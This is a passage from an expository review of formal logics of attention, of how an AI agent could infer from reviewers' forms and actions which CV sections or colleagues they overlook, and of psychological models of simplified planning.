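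That is an odd thing to think after watching the whole video. A viewer who believes she was watching for everything would more naturally conclude that there was no gorilla. To allow for this, Belardinelli and Bolander introduce default values. A default value is what a person assumes about a fact she doesn't attend to, and for g it can be g, ¬g, or no assumption at all. They replace Inertia with a rule called Defaulting: if e does not contain A_a g, then f contains Ann's default value for g. With the default ¬g, the update also removes the world with a gorilla, and Ann comes to believe ¬g.

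Defaults can also be correct. A viewer who never looks at the players' feet may assume they are wearing shoes, and she will usually be right.

The difference between uncertainty and false belief matters to a machine deciding whether to warn someone. Belardinelli and Bolander reuse the gorilla model for a doctor who is treating an injured person when a fire breaks out nearby. Here g means "there is a fire", and the doctor ends up believing ¬g. Her assisting robot knows that there is a fire and that she believes there isn't (g ∧ B_b B_a ¬g), so it has a reason to warn her.

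Default values solve the problem partly by assumption. The modeller chooses Ann's default, and the logic does not derive it from her confidence that she would have noticed a gorilla. Given the same default, a viewer who knew she was ignoring everything except the ball would also conclude that there was no gorilla. The model also treats everyone's defaults as common knowledge, so Bob knows Ann's default, Ann knows that he knows it, and so on. An AI agent watching a reviewer it has just met would not know the reviewer's defaults.

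### Putting the conditions on the arrows

Belardinelli and Bolander's event models are correct but very large. They need an event for each subset of the revealed facts, combined with each way that people might be attending to those facts. For m facts and n people, that is (1 + 2ⁿ)ᵐ events. The video with two facts and two viewers needs 25, and a hiring panel of five reading a CV with four facts would need more than a million.

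Belardinelli and colleagues avoid much of this growth by representing attention on the arrows between events instead of in the events. Each arrow in their edge-conditioned event models has a source condition, which must be true in the world where the arrow starts, and a target condition, which must be true in the world where it ends. The source condition describes what a person is actually attending to, and the target condition describes what she learns about her own attention.

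The video now needs only four events: both facts, only p, only g, and nothing. When both facts are revealed, Ann has one possible arrow for each state of her attention:

| Source condition (what Ann attends to) | Event she thinks occurred | Target condition (what she learns about her attention) |
|---|---|---|
| p and g | both facts | she attended to p and to g |
| p but not g | only p | she attended to p |
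| g but not p | only g | she attended to g |
| neither | nothing | none |

In the gorilla case only the second row applies, and it leads to the same beliefs as before. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that for any revelation of basic facts, the large and small models produce the same beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs.

The new format also separates what an event reveals from what a person attends to, which the older models combined. The gorilla is part of what the video reveals, while Ann's attention only determines how the event looks to her.

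Their main result on size compares ways to model revealing a single fact p to n people. An edge-conditioned model needs two events, "p" and "nothing", and three arrows per person: one for attending to p, one for not attending to it, and one for the case where nothing happened. Its size therefore grows in proportion to n, while any standard event model with the same effect needs at least 2ⁿ events. For ten people, the edge-conditioned model needs 2 events and 30 arrows, and a standard model needs at least 1,024 events.

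The proof uses the fact that each event in a standard model has a fixed set of arrows. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that p is false, and p is then revealed. Only the people who weren't attending should still have an arrow to a world where p is false. This requires one pattern of arrows if only Ann attends and another if only Bob does, and a single event can't have both. Each possible group of attentive people therefore needs its own event, and n people can form 2ⁿ groups.

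Conversely, any standard event model has an edge-conditioned equivalent whose size is at most proportional to the original's, and the two formats can express exactly the same things. Bolander used conditions on arrows in 2018, but only at the source. According to Belardinelli and colleagues, the reduction in size for attention models depends on having conditions at the target too.

The saving applies only to the number of people. An edge-conditioned model still has an event for every subset of the revealed facts, so a CV with 20 facts needs 2²⁰ events, or about a million, even if Ann is the only reader. Belardinelli and Bolander had already found a more compact description in 2023, which replaces the list of events and arrows with formulas that state the rules for them. These formulas grow only in proportion to the number of people and facts. However, they left open how to compute an update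 from the short description without first expanding it.

### Attention to any statement

So far, Ann could attend only to basic facts such as p and g. Belardinelli and colleagues let her attend to any statement the logic can express, including statements about what other people believe or attend to. They give each person an attention set in each world. Ann's set in world w, written A_a(w), contains all the statements she attends to in that world, and the formula A_a φ is true in w if φ is in that set.

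The rule for learning then becomes very simple. If an event reveals a set of statements Γ, Ann learns the statements that are both in Γ and in her attention set:

what Ann learns = Γ ∩ A_a(w).

She believes that the event revealed only these statements. As before, she also learns that she was attending to them.

This logic can describe many kinds of selective attention that the earlier logics could not. Ann may attend to a conditional statement, such as a theorem in a research talk, and miss the rest of the talk. She may also attend to Bob's attention to p, written A_a A_b p, as people do when they follow someone else's gaze.

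The meaning of A_a p also changes slightly. In the 2023 logic it meant attending to whether p is true, so Ann would learn the answer either way. Now it means attending to the statement p itself, and ¬p is a separate statement that may or may not be in her attention set. An investor who notices reports that her shares have risen but overlooks reports that they have fallen would have p in her attention set but not ¬p, so she would learn only the good news.

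### Ignoring what a person says

The more general logic can also describe neglect of people. When Bea sincerely says that p is true, everyone who takes it in learns that Bea believes p. Logicians therefore represent her remark as the revelation of B_b p. Suppose Ann listens to what Bea says about p but not to what Carl says about it. Belardinelli and colleagues write this as

A_a B_b p ∧ A_a B_b ¬p ∧ ¬A_a B_c p ∧ ¬A_a B_c ¬p.

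If Bea and Carl both say that p is true, the revelation contains B_b p and B_c p, but Ann learns only B_b p. To her, it is as if Carl hadn't spoken, so she doesn't judge him wrong or unconvincing. The teacher in Smith and Archer's classroom example is in a similar position.

For Ann to ignore Carl completely, no statement of the form B_c φ can be in her attention set, whatever φ is:

B_c φ ∉ A_a(w) for every statement φ.

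Because φ can be any statement, this is a schema, a pattern that covers infinitely many formulas. If Ann ignores Carl on only one subject, a modeller can restrict the schema to statements about that subject. The schema describes Ann's neglect of Carl but doesn't show whether that neglect is a bias.

The notation distinguishes several situations that look alike from outside. If Ann hears Carl but doesn't trust him, she believes that he believes p but doesn't believe p herself. If she ignores him, she forms no new belief about him. If she misses a point Carl makes in a meeting but takes it in when Bea repeats it, her attention set contains B_b p but not B_c p. If she would have noticed the same fact on a CV, the set also contains p itself, so she is neglecting Carl rather than the subject.

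### Principles for attention sets

By default, the logic places no restrictions on what an attention set may contain. Ann could attend to "p and q" but not to "q and p", or to p and q separately but not to the single statement "p and q". In the second case, she would learn both p and q from a page that reveals them as two statements, but nothing from a page that reveals them as one. Her beliefs would then depend on how the modeller happened to divide up the page.

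Modellers can avoid such results by adding what Belardinelli and colleagues call attention principles. Most of these are closure principles, which require that if some statements are in the set, certain others are too. None of them suits every situation.

| Principle | What it requires | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive closure | Ann attends to "φ and ψ" exactly when she attends to φ and also to ψ | She could follow either of two conversations, but not both at once |
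| Commutativity | Ann attends to "φ and ψ" exactly when she attends to "ψ and φ" | She reads the start of each paragraph closely and skims the end |
| Subformula closure | If Ann attends to a statement, she attends to every statement inside it | She follows what an analyst believes about a company's profits but never looks at the profits herself |
| Sublanguage closure | If Ann attends to a statement, she attends to everything that can be built from the same basic facts | She reads about publications on a CV but ignores what Carl says about them |
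| Attention introspection | Ann's attention set is the same in every world she considers possible | She believes she is attending to whether there is a gorilla, and she isn't |

Sublanguage closure is meant for people with a strong interest in one issue, who notice anything that bears on it. The only basic fact in B_c p is p, so under this principle anyone who attends to p must also attend to what Carl believes about p. An agent that adopted the principle could never find that Ann follows a subject closely but ignores one person's views on it, so it would miss this kind of prejudice.

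Attention introspection would be an equally poor choice for an agent in Ann's lab. The agent would have to assume that reviewers are never wrong about their own attention, but Ann overestimates hers.

### Attention and awareness

Attention sets closely resemble the awareness sets in a logic that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1988. Their logic of awareness addresses logical omniscience, a well-known flaw in possible-worlds models of belief. In these models, if Ann believes a statement, it is true in every world she considers possible. Everything that follows from it is also true in those worlds, so she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, including theorems nobody has proved yet. Fagin and Halpern gave each person a set of statements she is aware of and counted a belief as explicit only if it is in that set.

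Belardinelli and colleagues point out that before any event occurs, their models have the same structure as Fagin and Halpern's. Each person has a set of statements in each world, and either logic can leave that set unrestricted. But Fagin and Halpern's awareness set limits which of Ann's existing beliefs are explicit, while the attention set limits what she learns from a new event.

Suppose Ann read this morning that an applicant had won a prize, and is now thinking about lunch. If the prize has dropped out of her awareness set, she no longer explicitly believes that the applicant won it. Dropping it from her attention set would leave the belief intact, because attention only affected what she learned when she read the page. If she had not been attending to the prize then, she would not have learned that the applicant won it, even if she was aware of prizes in general. Similarly, Belardinelli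 and Bolander associate awareness with the statements a person can conceive of and reason with, and attention with what she perceives of an announcement.

Because attention does not restrict existing beliefs, the logic of attention does not solve the problem of omniscience. If Ann takes in two lines of a CV that together imply a third, in this logic she also believes the third, even if she skipped it and never made the connection. An agent using the logic would therefore underestimate how much a reader can miss.

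### What the logic cannot yet express

In this logic a statement is either in Ann's attention set or outside it, so the logic can't represent her skimming a section or half-hearing a remark. This all-or-nothing treatment fits poorly with the evidence that people who say they noticed nothing can still retain a trace of what was there. The logic also can't represent Ann misreading something, because she correctly learns whatever she attends to.

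Events don't change attention sets either, because the product update copies each person's set from the old world to the new one. A sudden noise therefore can't draw Ann's attention, and neither can an AI agent's reminder to read the diversity section. This may be the easiest gap to fill, because logicians already have event models that change facts as well as beliefs, and Belardinelli and colleagues say this feature is trivial to add to edge-conditioned models.

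The logic also has no limit on how much a person can attend to. In an earlier logic by Belardinelli and Rendsvig, each person has a limited number of units of attention, and each question takes a set number of them. Asking a question uses up those units, and the person gets the answer only if she had enough. In their example, a person with 15 units wants to know whether two theorems, p and q, are true. Proving either one takes 10 units, and looking up whether p implies q takes 5. If she tries to prove both at once, she needs 20 units, so she uses up all 15 and learns nothing. If she proves p first, she has 5 units left, looks up the implication, and learns q as well.

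An observer could not simply add this budget to the logic of general attention, because Belardinelli and Rendsvig assume that everyone knows which question each person is asking. The agent in Ann's lab is trying to find that out. They also model knowledge, which is always true, so nobody in their logic can wrongly believe that there was no gorilla or that she was looking out for one.

Belardinelli and colleagues explain that if Ann can attend to at most n statements and an event reveals more than n, their framework needs an order of priority to determine which ones she learns. For example, suppose she can take in two sections of a CV and ranks publications first, teaching second and diversity work third. She will miss the diversity section on a CV that has all three but read it on one with no teaching section. A limit and a ranking would predict this pattern, whereas a modeller who wrote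 a different attention set for each CV would only be recording it.

In 2025 they wrote that their next paper would take up this question, but it does not seem to have appeared by late 2026. Belardinelli's 2026 summer-school course, *Formal models of attention*, includes models of attention as a limited resource. Other logicians are working more generally on the resources needed to obtain information. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) label each piece of evidence with the budgets that would be enough to observe it. Their logics can then distinguish what is observable in principle from what someone can observe within a given budget. They are concerned with computer systems that have limited time, memory or energy, not with human readers.

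For an agent meant to correct people's mistakes, the most serious gap in this logic is that nobody can recover from a false belief. Suppose Ann has concluded that there was no gorilla, and the experimenter replays the tape while she attends to whether there is one. Real viewers were surprised by the replay and changed their minds, but in this logic Ann can't. Attentiveness allows her only worlds with a gorilla, but every world she considered possible was without one, so the update leaves her with no worlds. A person believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible, so with no worlds left, Ann believes every statement, including both that there was a gorilla and that there wasn't.

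The logic fails in the same way when people underestimate their own attention. Suppose Ann is certain that she isn't listening to the station announcements but takes one in anyway. Attentiveness keeps only worlds in which she was listening, and she considers none of those possible, so the logic cannot update her beliefs. It can still represent someone who overestimates how much she notices, as Ann does with the gorilla.

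Belardinelli and colleagues recommend a known remedy, ranking worlds by how plausible a person finds them, but they have not yet adapted their logic to use it. Ann would believe whatever is true in the most plausible worlds, and if an event ruled those out, she would fall back on the next most plausible. A related problem is how someone gives up a belief without adopting the opposite one. In an example from *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), Bob tells Alice only that p might be true. Similarly, an agent might want to tell Ann that there may be something in the CV she hasn't seen, without telling her what it is.

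## Deducing what a person overlooked

To find out what Ann missed, her lab's AI agent has to reason backwards from the report she files after reading to what she paid attention to. In the CV example, the agent reaches a definite answer in a few steps of elimination. How far it should trust that answer depends on several assumptions about Ann, the CV and the report.

### Four possibilities and one form

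Let p stand for "the applicant has published several papers in top-tier journals" and q for "the applicant has made significant contributions to diversity". Both are true. The agent has read the CV and knows that Ann has no information about the applicant yet, but it doesn't know which sections she favours.

The agent therefore considers four worlds possible. Both p and q are true in all of them, and they differ only in whether Ann attends to p, q, both or neither. After she reads the CV, the agent still can't tell which world it is in, but her beliefs are now different in each one.

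| What Ann attended to | What she believes after reading | What her report does to this possibility |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | Both p and q | The blank diversity field rules it out |
| Only p | p, with no view on q | It remains |
| Only q | q, with no view on p | Either field rules it out |
| Neither | No view on p or q | The completed research field rules it out |

Ann writes her report in an online form with separate text fields for topics such as research, teaching and diversity. She writes p under research and leaves the diversity field blank. Belardinelli and colleagues treat this as an event that reveals two statements to the agent, B_a p (Ann believes p) and ¬B_a q (she does not believe q). The agent rules out three of the four possibilities and correctly concludes that Ann attended to the publications but not to the diversity work. It still believes that Ann thinks she read everything,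 because nothing on the form has shown her otherwise.

The agent gets a single answer because each pattern of attention leads to a different combination of beliefs. The same method would work on a longer CV. Five sections allow 32 patterns of attention, and the agent could still narrow them to one using a form with one field per section, provided its assumptions held for every field.

### What the agent has to assume

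Written out in full, the deduction needs six premises:

1. The CV made q available to Ann.
2. She had no earlier belief about p or q.
3. If she attended to something, she came to believe it.
4. She had not forgotten it by the time she filled in the form.
5. A blank field means that she does not hold the belief.
6. The agent reads the form correctly.

The agent can conclude that Ann overlooked q without the premise about earlier beliefs. If the CV showed her q, and attending to q would have led her to believe it, remember it and write it down, then a blank shows that she didn't attend to it. The premise about earlier beliefs matters for completed fields. Suppose Ann had heard about the applicant's mentoring work at a conference. She could then fill in the diversity field without reading that section of the CV, and the agent would wrongly conclude that she had read it. Earlier knowledge therefore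 tends to hide oversights. The agent could check for such knowledge by asking reviewers what they know about an applicant before they open the CV.

It can be hard to tell whether q was available to Ann. Ann's copy of the CV may lack a page that the agent's copy has, or a link may lead only to an error message, as in the German experiment by Bartoš and colleagues. The diversity work might also be on the page but hard to find, say in a single line under "other activities".

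Psychologists' standard check for this is a full-attention trial, in which they show the display again and tell people to look for the extra object. Anyone who still can't see it probably missed it for some reason other than inattention. Nartker and colleagues left such trials out of their large study of inattentional blindness. A reviewer objected, in comments the journal eLife published with the paper, that without them nobody can tell how visible the shapes were to people who were looking for them. Nartker and colleagues explain that researchers often use these trials to exclude participants, which critics think makes inattentional blindness look rarer than it is. The reviewer replied that researchers can run the trials without excluding anyone, which seems right. Ann's lab could run a similar check by asking a few colleagues to search the same CV for diversity work. If they can't find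 it either, the problem is the CV's layout.

The premise that readers believe what they attend to is true by definition in the logic, but real readers are more sceptical. The statement q includes the judgement that the contributions were significant. Ann might read that the applicant organised a summer school for girls in physics and think this too minor to count, or suspect the applicant of exaggerating. She would then have attended to the section without believing q.

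A modeller can weaken this premise by treating the CV as revealing that the applicant claims q, just as the logic treats a remark by Carl as revealing what he believes. A sceptical reader who attends to the claim then learns that the applicant made it, whether or not she accepts it. The form would then need separate questions about what the CV says and what Ann thinks of it. Ann could still read the whole diversity section and miss one item, because even careful readers overlook things. In an article on the different ways people fail to see, Nartker and colleagues mention that people can miss a repeated word when carefully proofreading an email.

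If Ann reads thirty CVs on Monday and fills in the forms on Thursday, she may forget some of what she read, but the logic assumes she still remembers it. To test whether reviewers forgot a section or never read it, the agent could compare forms they complete immediately with forms they complete days later. Blanks should become more common as the delay grows if reviewers forgot the section, while the delay should make little difference if they never read it.

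Finally, the agent has to notice what Ann left out as well as what she wrote. In the example, Belardinelli and colleagues have it attend to four statements: B_a p, ¬B_a p, B_a q and ¬B_a q. If it attended only to the positive ones, it would learn from the form only that Ann believes p, and couldn't tell whether she read only about the publications or read everything. The agent would also go wrong if it checked only the diversity field and Ann had mentioned the summer school under teaching.

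A blank also differs from the word "none". In an extended version of the paper, Belardinelli and colleagues add a third statement, ¬B_a ¬q, to what the form reveals, so a blank means Ann has no view on q either way. The addition makes no difference in their example, because none of the four possibilities leads her to believe the applicant has done nothing for diversity. It would matter for a reviewer who assumes that whatever she didn't notice isn't there. She would probably write "none", which is stronger evidence of an oversight than a blank.

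### What a blank field can hide

The weakest premise is probably that a blank field means Ann had no belief. She may have left it blank because she had nothing interesting to say about the diversity work, was in a hurry, or thought the field was optional. Psychologists face a similar problem when people say they noticed nothing, and Nartker and colleagues ran their study to find out how much those reports can be trusted.

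In the first experiment, some people who denied noticing the red line could still say which side it was on. They may have just been unsure whether they had seen it, so people in the third experiment also reported how confident they were in their answer about noticing. Of the 5,296 people in the analysis, 204 said they were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. As a group, even they did better than chance at locating the line. Their sensitivity, or d′, was 0.34, where zero means pure guessing, compared with 0.51 for those who denied noticing the line in the first experiment.

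The same reviewer doubted this result because 18 of the 204 were highly confident that they had seen nothing and also highly confident about which side the line was on. The reviewer thought these 18 had probably misread the questions, and predicted that without them the group would do no better than chance. Nartker and colleagues replied that someone can coherently be sure they saw nothing and also sure that, if there was anything, it was on the left.

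Fourteen of the eighteen chose the correct side. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about 57% of the other answers were correct, which is close to the limit of what chance could explain. The next most confident group was about three times as large and did no better than guessing. The evidence that very confident people retain something is therefore fairly weak, although the result for everyone who noticed nothing is much stronger.

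The reviewer also estimated how many people the usual question misclassifies. In the first experiment, 107 people said they had noticed nothing, but 68 of them then chose the correct side and 39 the wrong one. If people without information guessed and were equally likely to pick either side, about 39 of the correct answers were lucky, which leaves 29 people who had some information. On this estimate, the share of people who missed the line falls from 28.6% to 20.9%. Across the five experiments, the reviewer estimated that the usual question overstates this share by about 1 to 8 percentage points. Nartker and colleagues reject the calculation because it divides people into those who saw the line and those who didn't, while they think perception comes in degrees.

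The reviewer's estimate is still useful to an agent that has to decide whether to believe a denial, because it implies that about 73% of the people who said they had noticed nothing had no usable information about where the line was. The figure doesn't apply directly to Ann, who had much longer than a fifth of a second to read the CV. A faint trace of something is also not the same as a belief about it. A second reviewer made this point with an earlier study in which people examining CT scans failed to notice a picture of a gorilla. The reviewer asked whether a correct guess about which lung it was in would mean that the person had seen it.

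The finding that people hold back from saying they noticed something may be more relevant to Ann's form. Nartker and colleagues measured a bias toward answering "no" of 0.31 in their second experiment, where a line flashed on the screen, and 0.85 in their fourth, even though the unexpected shape stayed on the screen for five seconds. They suggest that people may doubt what they saw, expect to be unable to describe it, or worry that noticing it would imply they weren't doing the task. Ann could have similar reasons for leaving the field blank. For example, she may be unsure whether a summer school counts as diversity work and want to avoid being wrong.

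People may also notice more than they report in experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers give people a false outcome for a choice they made and many don't seem to notice. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) report evidence from pupil size and behaviour that some people detect the switch but don't mention it.

To find out whether Ann saw the diversity section, the agent could ask her whether the summer school was for school pupils or for refugees, and have her guess if she doesn't know. Nartker and colleagues prefer questions like this, with two possible answers, to asking people directly whether they saw something, because people may be reluctant to take back an earlier answer. If asked directly, Ann might say no just to be consistent with her blank field.

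A single answer to such a question reveals little about Ann. She has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and if she gets it wrong she may have misread the question or remembered some other detail of the section. Five questions would be better, since someone guessing would get them all right only about 3% of the time. The questions would also draw her attention to the section, so the agent should ask them only after she has submitted the form.

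It would also help if Ann's form allowed for partial awareness by asking how clearly she remembers each section. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* describes studies in which apparent cases of unconscious perception disappeared when researchers replaced "seen" and "not seen" with a four-level scale from no experience to clear experience. Ann's answers would still rely on her judgement of her own reading, which the agent already knows is too generous.

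### From certainty to probability

Since each premise can fail, the agent does better to treat the blank as evidence than as proof. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that reviewers overlook the diversity section 30% of the time. A reviewer who overlooks it leaves the field blank with a probability of 0.95, because she occasionally knows about the work from elsewhere. A reviewer who attends to it leaves the field blank with a probability of 0.2. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that Ann overlooked the section:

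(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67.

The blank field raised the agent's estimate of the probability that Ann missed the section from 30% to 67%. If she had filled in the field, the estimate would have fallen to about 3%.

The 0.2 combines several of the premises. If an attentive reviewer believes what she reads 95% of the time, still remembers it 95% of the time and then writes it down 89% of the time, she completes the field about 80% of the time and leaves it blank the other 20%.

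Belardinelli and colleagues' deduction is the special case in which an attentive reviewer never leaves the field blank. If the chance of an attentive reviewer leaving it blank is zero instead of 0.2, the answer is 1 whatever the starting estimate. If the chance is 0.05, the answer is 0.89, and if it is 0.5, the answer is 0.45. The lab can improve the inference considerably by making the field compulsory and asking reviewers who looked but found nothing to write "nothing found", because a careful reviewer would then have little reason to leave it blank.

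### From one lapse to a habit

To look for a habit, the agent has to combine evidence from several CVs. Suppose random lapses cause reviewers to miss any given section 10% of the time, again as an illustration. The probability that a reviewer with no particular habit misses the diversity section in at least four of five CVs is

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005.

This is the probability of such a run if Ann has no habit, not the probability that she has none. To calculate the second, the agent also needs to know how common the habit is and how often it makes a reviewer miss the section. Suppose one reviewer in twenty has the habit and misses the section 80% of the time. Such a reviewer has about a 74% chance of missing it in at least four of five CVs. After seeing Ann do so, the agent should be about 99% sure that she has the habit.

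But the agent doesn't see misses. It sees blank fields, and attentive reviewers leave some of those too. With the figures above, a reviewer with no habit leaves a blank with a probability of

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.275.

The probability that Ann produces at least four blanks in five is then about 0.022, nearly fifty times the earlier figure. The agent's confidence that she has the habit falls from 99% to about 63%, so an agent that counted each blank as a miss would be far too confident.

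Collecting more forms will not always solve this, because the calculation assumes that each blank is independent of the others, which may be false. Suppose the 0.2 comes from one attentive reviewer in five who never fills in the diversity field. Five or even fifty blanks from Ann would then tell the agent little more than one blank would about whether she reads the section. The agent would need a different kind of evidence, such as her answers to questions about what the section said.

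Repeated blanks can also have a shared cause unrelated to diversity. If all five applicants used the same template, with diversity work on the last page, Ann may stop reading before the end. The agent could test this by moving the section to the first page in some copies. A large lab should also expect some false alarms. With 200 reviewers and six sections, the agent has 1,200 combinations to check. Even if it could see every miss directly, chance alone would produce a run like this about once in every two rounds of five CVs.

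The agent probably can't replace this deduction with a short test of how attentive Ann is in general. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* reports a study in which people took a flanker task, which measures how well they ignore distracting symbols next to a target, and another task that measured how quickly they switched attention. The scores, separately or together, did not predict who would notice an unexpected object in two tests of inattentional blindness.

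Experiments on inattentional blindness are also poorly suited to measuring one person's stable tendencies. Once people know that something unexpected may appear, they start looking for it, so Nartker and colleagues got only one critical trial from each participant and combined many people's answers into what they call a "super subject". The agent in Ann's lab can instead study Ann's own record, because reviewers read many CVs and expect the same sections in each.

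### Neglecting a person or a subject

Ann may habitually overlook people as well as topics. In Belardinelli and colleagues' logic, one person can ignore another on every subject or only on one. An observer can easily mistake either pattern for neglect of the subject itself, because people tend to talk about the things they work on.

Suppose Ann, Bea and Carl sit on a hiring panel. Bea usually comments on applicants' publications and Carl on their diversity work. The agent compares Ann's written summary of each meeting with a recording and finds that her summaries include 90% of Bea's points but only 20% of Carl's. Ann may be ignoring Carl, or she may be ignoring diversity work no matter who brings it up. The table shows what the agent would find under three explanations if both colleagues spoke on both topics. The figures are invented.

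| Explanation | Bea on publications | Bea on diversity | Carl on publications | Carl on diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann neglects Carl | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Ann neglects diversity work | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Ann neglects Carl only on diversity work | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% |

All three explanations predict the same figures for Bea on publications and Carl on diversity, the only combinations the agent has seen. More meetings of the same kind would make those figures more precise but wouldn't help the agent choose between the explanations, because the speaker and the topic would still change together. A meeting where Bea talks about diversity work would show whether Ann neglects the subject. If she doesn't, the agent would still need a meeting where Carl talks about publications to know whether she ignores him generally or only on diversity.

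Real results would rarely be this clear, and Ann may neglect both Carl and diversity to some extent. Suppose her summaries include 90% of Bea's points on publications and 70% on diversity, but 60% of Carl's points on publications and 40% on diversity. Averaged over the two topics, coverage is 80% for Bea and 50% for Carl, a gap of 30 points. Averaged over the two speakers, it is 75% for publications and 55% for diversity, a gap of 20 points. Carl trails Bea by 30 points on both topics, so there is no sign that Ann ignores him more on one than on the other.

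The agent needs enough remarks in each combination to tell a real difference from chance. With twenty in each, 18 against 4 is very unlikely to be chance, but 16 against 12 could easily be. The remarks should also be similar in length and importance, and Bea and Carl should take turns speaking first. Otherwise Ann might leave out Carl's points only because Bea had already made them.

Even a clear gap between Bea and Carl wouldn't show that Ann neglects men, junior colleagues or any other group Carl belongs to, since he may speak too quietly. The agent would need several speakers from each group to conclude that. It should also ask Ann after the meeting what Carl said, to check whether she heard him. If she can repeat his points and explain why she left them out, she was paying attention to him and disagreed.

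## Estimating attentional biases from actions

Ann's form was easy to interpret because it had a separate field for each section of the CV. Most activities leave no record like that. When Ann drives home in winter, an AI assistant in her car can observe only how she steers and brakes, not what she notices. If she drives over a patch of ice, the assistant has to infer whether she overlooked it and whether she tends to overlook ice.

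The logic of attention predicts what Ann believes but not what she does, so the assistant needs a forward model that predicts her actions from her attention. Cognitive scientists have built such a model and tested it on people, and a later team has worked out how to invert it to infer attention from actions.

### Planning on part of a task

People rarely plan with every detail of a task in mind. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021, published in *Nature* in 2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues propose that people choose which details to include, much as a cycling map and a road map of the same town show different things. Ho and colleagues call this simplified version of the task a construal. It contains only some of the task's objects.

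In their example, someone wants to pull a coffee table across a living room. If the construal includes the table but not the couch, the plan seems fine, but the person backs into the couch when carrying it out. The model therefore scores a construal by what happens in the real task. The value of a construal C is

VOR(C) = U(π_C) − |C|,

where π_C is the best plan for the task as construed, U(π_C) is how well that plan works in the real task, and |C| is the number of objects in the construal. (VOR stands for "value of representation".) The best construal includes the objects that would spoil the plan if the person ignored them, and nothing else. Ho and colleagues call this value-guided construal.

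In a maze where a person loses one point per step, an obstacle blocks the direct route, and the way around it takes 12 steps. Someone who includes the obstacle when planning loses about 12 points in all, including one for representing it. Someone who leaves it out plans to walk straight through, gets stuck and loses a point at every attempt, for a total of about 100 because the model slightly discounts later steps. Including an obstacle in a corner that no sensible route comes near would subtract a point and bring no benefit.

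People don't always find the best construal, so the model gives each one a probability that rises with its value:

P(C) ∝ exp[VOR(C) / α].

This is called a softmax rule. When α is small (0.1 in the experiments), the best construals get nearly all the probability. The probability that a person represents an obstacle is the sum of the probabilities of the construals that contain it.

Like Sims's theory of rational inattention, the model subtracts a penalty for attention from its benefit, but the penalty depends on the number of objects instead of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues calculated the value of every possible construal (128 for a maze with seven obstacles). They use the model as a standard for how well people simplify and leave open how people do it, without claiming that people evaluate every construal.

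### What people noticed in the mazes

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a blue dot through 12 on-screen mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. When the model's prediction for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, people's ratings were about 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

Because these ratings depend on introspection, Ho and colleagues also tested memory. After each maze, they showed 78 people two obstacles and asked which one had been in it. Some mazes had "critical" obstacles, which affected the best choice of route but were far from it. For example, an obstacle might close off one side of a maze, so that anyone who takes it into account goes the other way and never comes near it. The model predicts that people will represent such obstacles however far away they are, and people did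 remember them better than irrelevant obstacles close to the route. An assistant in Ann's car therefore shouldn't assume that she noticed only what she drove past.

People might have remembered some obstacles just because they stood out or because they had to steer around them. Ho and colleagues tested this with two groups who didn't need to plan. In one, 88 people saw patterns identical to the mazes for as long as the planners had studied them, but did an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people collected breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without working out a route.

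The model still predicted what the planners remembered after Ho and colleagues controlled for these groups' answers. Its coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.58 for recall accuracy, and from 0.175 to 0.054 for awareness ratings. The larger proportional drop for awareness ratings suggests that much of the pattern in them comes from looking at a maze and moving through it, with or without a plan.

In another experiment, people had to hover over an obstacle with the mouse to reveal it. They were more likely to reveal obstacles the model rated as worth representing, and hovered over these for longer. Ho and colleagues also compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors, such as distance from the best path and several methods of searching through possible moves. On all nine measures, removing value-guided construal from the model that combined these predictors caused the largest or second-largest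 loss of fit.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) presents a newer model, in which a person mentally tries out possible routes and builds up a picture of the maze along the way. The model's predictions correlate with how often people hovered over each obstacle at 0.88 in one experiment and 0.95 in another, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. The better fit may be partly because people in these experiments had to discover the obstacles one at a time, which suits a step-by-step model. It is still a reason to doubt that people settle on a construal first and plan afterwards.

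### Old habits and nearby objects

People sometimes keep a construal after it has stopped being useful. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, suggest that this happens because people avoid the mental effort of representing details and of switching between representations. Two preregistered online studies, which let people choose between different families of simplified representations, supported both parts of this explanation. Avoiding the effort of switching could explain functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role.

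A driver could show the same rigidity. After an hour on a motorway, Ann may turn into a residential street and keep ignoring the roadside because she hasn't yet changed her construal. An assistant that didn't account for the effort of switching construals might wrongly conclude that she has a bias against noticing parked cars.

An obstacle's location also affects whether people notice it. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ratings from 323 people in two of Ho and colleagues' experiments and ran a new experiment with 35 people. If someone was aware of one obstacle, they also tended to be aware of the two closest to it and less aware of those furthest away. The original model doesn't predict this, because it ignores the distance between obstacles except where that affects the plan.

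To account for it, they added a "spotlight" of attention three squares wide. Their revised model averages the original prediction for an obstacle with the mean prediction for its neighbours:

new P = ½ × (original P + mean P of obstacles within three squares).

For example, suppose the original model gives an irrelevant obstacle a 10% chance of being in the construal, and its two neighbours 90% and 70%. The neighbours' average is 0.8, so the obstacle's new probability is ½ × (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.45. The same averaging makes an important obstacle among irrelevant ones less likely to be in the construal.

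The spotlight model predicted awareness better than the original in all three datasets. In the new experiment, the improvement came only from mazes where the relevant obstacles were spread over both halves of the screen. When those obstacles were all on one side, people were already closer to the original model's predictions. The 35 participants had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen while planning, and eye tracking confirmed that they mostly did, so the pattern doesn't depend on eye movements.

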